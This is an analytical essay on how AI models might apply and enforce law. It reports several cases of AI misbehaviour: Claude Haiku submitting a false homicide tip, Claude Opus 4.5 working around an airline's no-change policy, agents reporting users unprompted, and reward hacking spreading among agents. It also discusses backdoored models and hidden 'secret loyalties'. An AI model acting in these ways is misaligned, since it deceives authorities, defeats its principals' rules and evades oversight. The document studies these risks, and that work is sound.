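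The effect could be more serious on appeal. A supervisor who asks the model whether the caseworker was right to demand $200 has already suggested an answer. If the model agrees, the supervisor may treat its response as an independent check.

Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o disregarded sympathy for a defendant, but a test of how a model responds to sympathetic facts in a file is a poor guide to how it responds to the user's opinion. The two exert different kinds of pressure, and a model that resists the first may still give way to the second.

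### Political slant

A model's political slant favours the same side regardless of who uses the model. It can have little effect on how the model interprets a rule such as a ten-day limit, because supporters of every party would count the days the same way. It can have more effect on how the model interprets a standard such as "good cause". It can also affect which files the model selects for investigation, even when the norm is a clear rule.

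The Administration for Children and Families uses tools to screen grants for diversity programmes, and a model's trained behaviour could affect which grants these tools flag. Suppose 1,000 grants contain some mention of equity. A model with one slant might flag 300 of them, and one with the opposite slant might flag 100. Officials would examine the flagged grants and could correct mistakes there, but they would probably never see the mistakes among the 900 grants that the second model didn't flag.

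Officials often have lawful discretion to decide which breaches to pursue first, and a model that follows their published priorities does not distort the law. A problem arises when a model's preference for pursuing some breaches over others comes from training and nobody with authority over enforcement chose it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a less visible way for bias to enter policymaking. When an official asks a model for policy options, the model has to list one first, and when asked for evidence, it selects which facts to include. Even if the official revises the memo thoroughly, the revision may still start from the model's choices. The think tank argues that small biases of this kind can have large effects in government, but does not measure them.

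### Unprompted reporting

People who notice a breach often decide not to report it, and the law usually allows this. An AI agent that can read someone's files and send email may make that decision for them. To find out how often this happens, Jeong and colleagues created 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces. In each one, an agent works through a user's documents for an ordinary task, such as writing a summary. Five documents contain evidence of a problem and five are routine. The agent also has a list of contacts inside and outside the organisation whom it could tell.

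The problems vary in seriousness. In one scenario, according to a battery company's internal memo, house fires and burn injuries have reached the threshold for a mandatory report, while its managers discuss how to avoid the word "fire". Other scenarios involve problems that organisations normally handle themselves, such as unapproved use of AI or private use of an employer's property. Some involve personal matters that may not be breaches, such as a plan to change jobs or the user's political beliefs.

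Six of the ten models reported a user to somebody else without explicit instructions. Several of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in at least 3–30% of cases, while some other models reported nobody. A few rounds of changes to the instructions raised almost every model's reporting rate above 75%, so an organisation can easily make an assistant report its users. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes inferred from its instructions that the employer was monitoring staff, and in several cases it reported the employer to outside regulators by email instead.

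Not all unprompted reporting would be excessive. The battery company has a legal duty to report, and an email to the regulator could prevent more injuries. Reporting is excessive when the agent passes on a minor matter that the law leaves to the people involved, or treats lawful private conduct as suspicious. Unprompted reporting would also make enforcement uneven, because it would depend partly on which model an organisation bought, which has no bearing on guilt. If one model reports 3% of a certain kind of breach and another reports 30%, 1,000 identical breaches will produce 30 reports in organisations that bought the first model and 300 in those that bought the second.

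Other examples of such reporting also come from artificial situations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a test scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety check. Claude kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau noted that researchers had constructed the situation, which makes it harder to know what the result proves. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models*, a commentary on earlier tests in which models tried to contact the police, found no sign that this had happened outside research.

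### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 a model sent false information to a real police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour.

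Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. If an investigator had taken the tip seriously, the police might have searched for a witness who did not exist or questioned people who lived on that street. That would have been too much enforcement at the detection stage, but the spam filter prevented it.

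The incident shows that a model can make a false report to the police during a routine task, but not how often this is likely to happen. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of test runs affected. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

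The tip also differs from the whistleblowing tests, in which a model found evidence of wrongdoing and decided to tell someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no evidence, and wrote the tip because it was looking for a task to complete. A filter that checks whether a model has good grounds to report its user would not have applied.

Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, but that explanation fits the tip poorly. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. They were presumably meant to keep the test from affecting other people, so any reasonable tester would have wanted the model not to submit the tip, even though the wording did not clearly forbid it.

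### Letter and purpose at an airline

Claude Opus 4.5 found a similar gap in an airline's rules during τ²-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, so the expected response was a refusal. Instead, the model looked for a series of permitted steps that would give the passenger a different flight. The airline's policy is not a legal norm, but it raises the same problem of interpretation.

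The model found two ways round the rule. In some runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In others it used a separate provision that let any passenger change cabin. It moved the passenger from basic economy to ordinary economy, changed the flight as the ordinary economy rules allowed, and sometimes moved the passenger back.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade as an insightful and legitimate solution, but adds that finding ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card released with it says that such methods conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. Both descriptions can be right, because the result depends on which steps the model takes.

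Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $200 and an ordinary economy ticket costs $300. If the airline bans changes to basic economy tickets so that it can charge more for flexibility, a passenger who pays $100 to upgrade before changing flights has paid the normal price for that flexibility, and the ban still serves its purpose. If the model then moves the passenger back to basic economy and the airline refunds the $100, the passenger has changed flights for free and the ban has no effect. If the purpose is instead to keep passengers on the flights they first booked, perhaps so that the airline can plan ahead, even the paid upgrade defeats it.

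The wording supports the model less than it first appears to, because it is ambiguous. The policy allows passengers to change cabin "without changing the flights", which could mean that passengers need not change flights in order to change cabin, or that only passengers who keep their flights may change cabin. The model adopted the first reading. A human agent might have done the same, but even a strict reader had to choose between the two.

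Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly stated that it aimed to prevent every route to a change. An agency could amend its instructions in the same way, but someone has to find the gap first, and a legislature usually takes much longer than a company to amend its text.

The airline case also makes scores on the test harder to interpret. After Anthropic corrected several faults in the airline tasks and their grading, including the treatment of loopholes, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70% to 77.4%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of the test, including wrong answers in the key and policies that contradict themselves. A model can therefore score low because it read the policy more carefully than the person who wrote the answers.

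The model's apparent reason for helping is more troubling for law than the loopholes it used. In one case, a simulated passenger needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family, and the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Anthropic concluded that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. If so, a passenger who mentions a bereavement might get a new flight while one who gives no reason is refused, even though the policy makes no exception for grief. The model's written reasoning is only weak evidence that empathy was the cause. A better test would be to give the model the same request with and without the death and compare how often it uses a loophole.

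By contrast, sympathy had little effect on Posner and Saran's models. This may be because Posner and Saran asked their models to decide as judges, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 was there to help a customer. A model that handles excuses for an office as a helpful assistant could therefore be more lenient than tests of the same model as a judge would suggest.

In the airline's case, the result was too little enforcement, because passengers avoided a restriction they had accepted when they bought their tickets. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* responds by asking whom the model was supposed to be aligned to, a question the passenger and the airline would answer differently.

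Literal reading can also produce too much enforcement if the model has a different goal. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which models were told to maximise their bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478, by taking the instruction literally and disregarding customers' satisfaction and basic ethics. A benefits office that told a model to maximise recovered overpayments would risk similar behaviour. In cases like that of the claimant in hospital, the model could demand the maximum permitted, $200, every time. Each demand might be upheld on appeal, even though the model had chosen the amount to maximise recoveries.

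### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as the developer, a foreign state or an official in the government that uses the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, drawing on a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes this from a backdoor, where a model behaves normally until it meets a specific trigger. A secretly loyal model looks for any opportunity to help its beneficiary. A secret loyalty also differs from a political slant because it serves a specific person or organisation instead of a general outlook.

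The technical evidence is about backdoors. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a surprisingly small number of tainted training documents can create such a trigger. These results make a broader hidden loyalty more plausible, but they do not show that anyone has put one into a model that a government uses.

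A model's hidden loyalty could affect any stage of enforcement. The model might overlook evidence against its beneficiary, doubt the witnesses on the other side, interpret a standard generously or recommend a small penalty. Anthropic has described simulated case studies in which AI agents did some of what this would require when they altered records, mislabelled a transcript and steered a human coworker. These agents were not known to serve a hidden beneficiary, but altered records would make it hard for an agency to establish the facts whatever the model's motive.

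The Foundation for American Innovation's main concern is that the US executive branch has little reason to check whether AI models are loyal to it. The government bodies equipped to test advanced models belong to that branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but less incentive to find loyalty to their own leaders. The executive branch also has great influence over AI companies because it buys their products, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of these companies. A company in this position might adapt its models to the government's preferences without being ordered to.

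The argument identifies a motive and an opportunity but gives no example of a planted loyalty. Its last step also covers open, lawful conduct, such as a company adjusting a product to suit a customer. Secrecy matters for enforcement because courts and voters can object to a government's published decision to audit large companies before small ones, but have no published decision to challenge if a model has learned to spare an ally's companies.

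An official who wanted to protect an ally could also tell an obedient model to do it. That would be simpler than training a loyalty into the model, but the instruction might remain in the system's records, and a law-following AI would be designed to refuse it. A trained loyalty would not appear as an instruction in any case file.

A model loyal to the government could spare its allies with very little effect on overall figures. Suppose a tax agency uses a model to select 5% of 10,000 companies for audit, and an ally of the government owns 40 of them. An unbiased model would select about two of the ally's companies. If a loyal model selected none and did not choose other companies in their place, the total number of audits would fall from 500 to 498. Each decision not to audit could be lawful on its own, and an unbiased random selection would also miss all 40 companies about 13% of the time.

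## Errors repeated across cases and over time

A model that secretly spares 40 companies hardly changes an agency's totals, and an unintentional error can go unnoticed for the same reason. An error rate is the share of all cases that a system gets wrong, so it does not show whom the errors affect.

### One error rate, two different rules

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 late-report cases a year, and that 5,000 of the claimants were in hospital for most of the ten-day reporting period. An appeal court has ruled that such a stay is good cause, so the law permits only one answer in their cases. If officials err in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent of one another and of the type of case, they get about 5,000 cases wrong, including about 250 of the hospital cases. The number of errors in hospital cases would rarely fall below 220 or rise above 280 by chance.

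A model that interprets "good cause" to exclude hospital stays, but decides everything else correctly, also gets 5,000 cases wrong, the same 5% error rate. But its errors all fall on the 5,000 hospital patients, who must all repay. The officials would give 95% of these patients the excuse the law provides, while the model gives it to none, so the office is in effect applying a different rule to them. The statute has not changed, and a patient who took the case to court should win, but those who simply pay don't get the excuse the law gives them.

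An auditor who checks 200 random files from either office would expect to find about ten errors. In the model's office all ten would be hospital cases, while in the officials' office usually no more than one would be. Since the expected count is the same, the auditor has to look at which files contain errors to tell the offices apart.

Review by the same model is also less likely to correct errors than review by a second official. If another official reconsiders the 250 wrong decisions with the same independent 5% chance of error, about 12 or 13 will stay wrong. All 5,000 of the model's wrong decisions would probably stay wrong if the same model reconsidered them.

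One advantage of the shared error is that once somebody finds it, a single correction repairs every case. People share errors too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. An office whose manual misstated the hospital rule could wrong all 5,000 patients without any AI. Real officials are not fully independent, so the practical question is how much more a model's errors overlap than theirs do.

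### Three reviewers and three copies

If three reviewers each err with probability p, independently, the chance that a majority is wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three reviewers make mistakes independently, each with probability p, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where the first term covers two wrong reviewers and the second covers three. At p = 0.05 the result is 0.00725, or about 0.7%, so an office that would make 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 files with a single reviewer would make about 725. Three copies of a model that share the same misreading all fail on the same 5,000 files, and their majority vote corrects none of them.

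Real panels of models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model was wrong if it disagreed with their majority. Kohli then converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

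n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula three would be worth about 1.7, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94% by majority vote. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven, so an official should not treat unanimity as proof that an answer is correct.

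Errors overlap even more among copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters and did no better together than one model alone.

Buying models from different companies only partly protects an agency from repeated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A model that graded other models' answers also overrated the less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. An agency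 that has one model audit another could get an overly favorable result for the same reason.

Some of this overlap may arise because some questions are harder than others. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models can succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without depending on each other in any meaningful way, so how much agreement is "too much" depends on the baseline. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping the pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed, but this explained only a small part of the gap on the main set of questions. The hospital patients lose out whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the remedy. If models fail together because a question is hard, a model from another company will probably fail as well.

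These tests used sentences and exam questions. There is less evidence from law, and it is mixed. Models largely agreed on the Thai bar exam but disagreed about the EU's AI Act.

### The same model everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. The term comes from farming, where a farm that plants a single crop can lose it all to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions that common ranking models meet, at some level of accuracy each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does,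 although both would do better if both used human evaluators.

The proof starts from the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. If the firm adopts the algorithm at that level, it gains nothing, but its more accurate choice when it hires first leaves its rival a weaker pool, so the two firms together lose. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, and the two together still lose.

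This result depends on applicants competing for limited places, so it could apply to public housing or research grants. But excusing one benefit claimant does not prevent another from being excused, so a more accurate shared model would make fewer mistakes in total. The remaining objection is about who bears those mistakes.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made that objection in 2022. As Hedden and Raghavan recount it, a person rejected by one employer's algorithm can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses that algorithm, they will all reject the same person. Creel and Hellman think this is wrong even when the excluded people do not all belong to one social group.

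Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work however the firms choose, though monoculture may change which ten. They accept that this no longer holds if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because using different algorithms then gives a candidate several chances to pass. They set this case aside for hiring because it assumes that more algorithms would create more jobs.

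Legal entitlements usually depend on meeting a threshold. A claimant either has good cause or does not, and the law does not limit how many claimants can be excused. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply therefore does not apply to the hospital patients. A simulation by Kim and colleagues indicates how many people can be rejected everywhere. Each of 20 firms ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Random rankings would leave about 0.3% of applicants without any interview, but when each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% had none.

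In hiring, competition should limit the harm from repeated errors, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in such a market and concludes that it poses no grave risk to overall welfare. But a benefits office has no rivals and gains nothing by finding a claimant it wrongly refused.

Creel prefers that firms randomise, so that nobody fails everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, which in their simulations hired better candidates than keeping the algorithms separate. Either remedy could still wrong the hospital patients. If one of three models misreads "good cause", assigning the 5,000 files at random would wrong about 1,667 patients, whereas a majority vote would wrong none. If two of the three misread it, random assignment would wrong about 3,333 and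 the vote would wrong all 5,000. Voting is better only if most of the models are right about that class, which the office may not know. A patient with a right to the excuse also has a complaint against random assignment that a job applicant may not have.

A better remedy would be to obtain accurate models that fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on doing this and cites earlier work showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. An office therefore has some room to choose models that differ from one another without losing accuracy.

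Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it stops people from learning. They simulated users who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. These users may never retry an option that did badly early on by chance. When Hedden and Raghavan split the users into groups that shared no results, society more often identified the better option. In a benefits office, if some officials excuse a type of illness and others do not, managers can compare how reliably the two groups of claimants report afterwards. They cannot make that comparison if a single model refuses everybody.

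### A goal that outlives its founders

When officials retire, their replacements sometimes ask why the office does things a certain way. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could end this kind of turnover altogether. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that ending turnover would then be feasible, but say little about how likely it is.

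- P1: An institution can store a detailed goal without loss, using error-correcting codes and copies in many places. The store can be an AI that has learned the goal and can judge situations its founders never imagined.
- P2: AI staff can be aligned with that goal, so the institution no longer depends on people who age, die, change their minds or rebel.
- P3: The institution can detect and correct any drift in its AI staff.
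- P4: If it also has unchallenged economic and military power, it can stop outsiders from disrupting it.
- Conclusion: Such an institution could pursue its goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues consider P1 and P4 solid and are less sure of the other two. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

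The argument for P2 does not require a general solution to alignment. AI of about human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to align a system far more capable than its overseers. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned competitors, which would let it use alignment methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. Finally, the AI's values need only be similar enough to the founders'. A system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can handle some borderline cases differently from how the founders would, as long as it stops every flagrant violation.

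The last of these reasons does not carry over well to applying the law. Much of the difficulty with "good cause" comes from borderline cases, and an AI that was right about every obvious excuse could still misjudge all 5,000 hospital patients. Being "similar enough" may keep an institution stable without making it faithful to the law.

Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that an AI has drifted after learning new information. The examples here come from the invented benefits office.

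- The AI's wishes plainly contradict values that the original version stated clearly. The office's model starts to demand money from people who reported on day eight.
- A less-informed version, given a short but faithful summary, is confident that the newer one has broken a rule it never wanted broken. A fresh copy learns that the office no longer accepts any illness as an excuse, and objects.
- The AI's judgement depends on something that it would itself call irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. The claimant wins if the model reads her hospital letter before her payslip, and loses if it reads them the other way round.

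The third sign is the most useful for law because checking for it means testing whether an excluded factor changes the decision. Many of the models that changed their answers when insurance questions were reworded would fail that test today.

However, all three signs depend on a change or an inconsistency, so a model that has misread "good cause" in the same way since its first day shows none of them. The second sign can also give a false alarm. If an appeal court overturns the office's old reading, a copy of the model stored before the ruling may object to decisions that are now correct. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that a summary can make a good decision sound terrible, and suggest that the older version should object only on very strong grounds.

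### Votes among agents that read each other's work

To prevent random drift, Finnveden and colleagues propose that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and decide it by majority vote. If five reviewers each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. They say explicitly that redundancy removes uncorrelated errors, but it is hard to keep errors uncorrelated among systems that work together.

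*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

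In one experiment with teams, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. If three agents read the same record and decided separately, a majority would cheat about 0.5% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. A majority vote meant to remove errors would therefore make cheating more likely once the record contained an accepted cheat.

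Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer that checked the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In another test, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Cheating also spread without any labels through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three further rounds.

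Finnveden and colleagues recommend resetting AI systems often, and some of Vaid's results support this by showing that a reset mostly worked. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how violations spread than of how often they begin.

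An institution that applies law would find it hard to isolate its agents from one another. Courts and agencies expect later decision-makers to read and follow earlier decisions, because claimants with the same facts should get the same result. A file of past decisions that nobody overturned is much like Vaid's record of accepted work. Vaid quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which justified its cheating by noting that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". A caseworker could defend an unlawful office custom in nearly the same words. Isolating agents would make their errors more independent, but it would also lead them to treat like cases differently more often.

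The timing of a correction may matter as much as its content. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In a benefits office, this would be a reason to check a new reading of "good cause" before the first decision based on it enters the shared file, because an appeal that succeeds two years later may come too late to stop the copying.

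### Faithful and still harmful

Even if an institution applied its law without error for centuries, the result would be bad if the law was unjust. The judges in Hart's Nazi example could serve their law faithfully, but only while they lived and the regime lasted, and it was defeated in war after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, though they would welcome stable protection for some basic human rights.

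A reasonable law can also become a bad one while its words stay the same. A statute might cap damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. After a century of 3% annual inflation, that cap would be worth about $13,000 in today's money, and a perfectly faithful court would still enforce it.

The harm depends largely on what the institution is faithful to. One that stores the instruction "apply the $250,000 cap" will keep applying that figure even after the legislature changes it, while one that stores "apply whatever cap the legislature has in force" will apply the new figure. Finnveden and colleagues favour something close to the second, an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But they also note that an institution that feared drift enough could shield its AI systems from troublesome arguments and halt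 progress in philosophy; in a court, the same shielding would keep out arguments that might have changed its rulings.

Even under the second instruction, the institution must decide what counts as a valid act of the legislature. If it misreads the rules on who may vote or how a bill becomes law, and every copy makes the same mistake, voters cannot correct the error by passing another law, because the same institution will decide whether that law is valid.

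## Enforcement without gaps or leniency

An institution can also change what a law does without misreading it, by applying it every time someone breaks it. Perfect enforcement means that the authorities detect and sanction every breach. No legal system has come close to it, and some legal scholars think reaching it would amount to changing the law, even if every decision were correct.

The argument starts from the fact that officials enforce most rules against only some of the people who break them. Lawmakers expect this when they set duties and penalties, and the public relies on it, for example by driving a little over the limit on an empty road. If AI allowed officials to catch everyone, the same rules would impose a much heavier burden that no legislature had voted for.

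Suppose clerks in the benefits office used to open a file on one in five late reports, and a model now opens a file on all of them. Every demand it sends may be lawful, and none of its decisions depends on a factor the law excludes, so the office meets both parts of the working definition of faithful application. But most claimants could previously miss the deadline without consequence, and missing it now costs them money. Either the office has changed something other than the law, or the clerks' leniency was part of the law.

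### What a 2% chance of detection is worth

Stigler (1974) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that cost is the decisive reason a society gives up complete enforcement. Enough police officers could identify almost every speeding car, but few societies would pay for them. As a first approximation, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A $200 fine with a 2% chance of detection costs an offender $4 on average. Certain detection raises that to $200, fifty times as much, without any change to the statute.

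Stigler built on a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, who treated a possible offender as someone considering a gamble:

expected utility = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where Y is the money value of the gain, f is the fine, p is the probability of detection and conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. For someone who values every dollar equally, this simplifies to Y − pf. A driver who gains $10 by speeding comes out $6 ahead on average when p is 2%, and $190 behind when detection is certain. Over 100 such trips, the driver would expect two fines in the first case and 100 in the second.

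Detecting every speeding driver would affect how people drive more than it would affect fines. Suppose drivers speed on 10,000 trips a month. If the police detect 2% of these, they issue 200 fines and collect $40,000. If detection becomes certain and drivers stop speeding on 95% of those trips, the police issue 500 fines and collect $100,000, and 9,500 trips become slower. Whether the slower trips are a gain depends on whether the limit was set at a speed that is dangerous, or somewhat lower because everyone expected drivers to exceed it.

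Perfect enforcement would multiply the expected penalty most for minor offences. Stigler expected the state to pursue serious offenders harder, so they are already more likely to be caught. If the police catch half of those who commit a serious offence, perfect enforcement only doubles its expected penalty.

The argument is weakest in its claim about lawmakers. Stigler described what a rational society would do, which is little evidence of what a legislature had in mind when it chose $200. Some lawmakers seem to want more enforcement than they get. According to Hermansen, in *From legislative micromanagement to litigation evergreens*, EU lawmakers have increasingly invited individuals and firms to enforce EU law as the European Commission has become more selective. The claim therefore needs to be checked for each law. It also fits penalties better than repayments. The $200 that the benefits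 office demands is money it overpaid, and the sum would be the same whether the office caught one late report in fifty or all of them. The claim could still apply to the ten-day deadline, since a legislature might have allowed more time if it had expected officials to act on every late report.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) offers a way to ask whether leniency belongs to the law. It draws on the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's observation that a law against theft is really two laws. A conduct rule forbids the public to steal, and a decision rule requires judges to punish anyone convicted of stealing. A judge who sentences a thief is following the decision rule, although people usually say that the judge "applies" the rule against stealing. Because the two rules are separate, lawmakers could make the decision rule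 more lenient than the rule the public hears. How closely the two should match is a question of policy that logic cannot settle.

Dan-Cohen separated the two kinds of rule by imagining the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, a condition he called acoustic separation. Lawmakers could then tell the public that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and tell judges to excuse people who really did not know it. The public would have a strong reason to learn the law, and ignorant defendants would still go free. Real courts can come close to this. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might boldly declare that ignorance is no excuse while excusing ignorant defendants in technical language that few non-lawyers would follow.

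On this account, an AI official should apply the decision rules because they are addressed to officials. In the benefits office, "report within ten days" is a conduct rule, and an instruction not to pursue a first report that is less than three days late would be a decision rule. A model that learned only the statute would treat every late report as a reason to demand money, because it would apply the claimants' rule as if it were the whole of the caseworkers' rule.

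Decision rules are hard to find because many of them exist only as habits. Dan-Cohen's test is whether the rule would be a message for the officials' room if the two rooms were real. A clerk who drops small cases because the office has too many letters is responding to a shortage, and nobody would send that as an instruction. The custom of accepting any hospital letter that overlaps the ten days looks more like a message, because it spares sick people an argument. On this test, customary leniency is part of the law if it serves a policy of the legal system; otherwise it is a gap. But Dan-Cohen makes the answer depend on which policies an interpreter ascribes to the system, so two careful people could classify the same custom differently.

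AI would also make it harder to hide leniency from the public. A caseworker's leniency is hard to plan around because the next caseworker may be stricter, whereas a model that accepts every report up to three days late will do so thousands of times. Advisers who compare their clients' results will soon notice, and the ten-day deadline will in practice become a thirteen-day one. Dan-Cohen called this a conduct side effect of a decision rule. He thought that sending different messages to officials and the public was compatible with the rule of law but left moral dilemmas that no legal system can escape. The practice is also hard to reconcile with Fuller's demand that official action match the declared rule. Dan-Cohen limited his claims to criminal law, where the law may keep its deterrent value if few people know about an excuse. The case for keeping leniency quiet is weaker in a benefits office.

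### One lawyer and 1.5 million websites

European data-protection law, where official enforcement has been sparse, provides the best evidence of what happens when violations become easy to detect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) counts 4,206 enforcement decisions in the regulation's first five years, or about 840 a year.

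In January 2022 a Munich court held that a website using Google Fonts, a free typeface service, had violated the GDPR because loading the fonts from Google's servers passed each visitor's IP address to the company. An Austrian lawyer then used automated tools to find sites doing the same thing and threatened their operators with lawsuits. *Schadenersatzforderung wegen Google Fonts* (2022), a set of webinar slides from the Austrian business chamber (WKO), describes three waves of letters that July and August, all from one lawyer for one client. By the end of August they had reached several hundred businesses, including pharmacies, doctors and newspapers. Each letter asked for €100 in damages and €90 in costs, according to EFDPO's *Information event about Google Fonts in Austria* (2022).

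Merane and Stremitzer (2025), in *Automated Private Enforcement*, measured the effect on 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years. They compared the change in Austria with the change in other countries over the same period to remove Europe-wide trends. Within three months, non-compliance in Austria fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half, which implies that a little over 45% of sites had been breaking the rule. Even if each of the roughly 840 official decisions a year had concerned a different site in this sample, only about 1 in 1,800 sites would have faced one each year. Max Planck Law's summary of the study, also titled *Automated Private Enforcement*, reports that the campaign deterred operators in general as well as those it targeted. It warns that as the cost of each extra case approaches zero, under-enforced rules "can flip into over enforcement".

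Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cites this research for the concern that comprehensive automated monitoring could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. The study only partly supports that concern. It shows that cheap detection can change behaviour within three months, even when the demand is only €190. But the campaign covered one kind of breach in one country, and roughly half of the offending sites had still not complied after three months, so enforcement was far from perfect.

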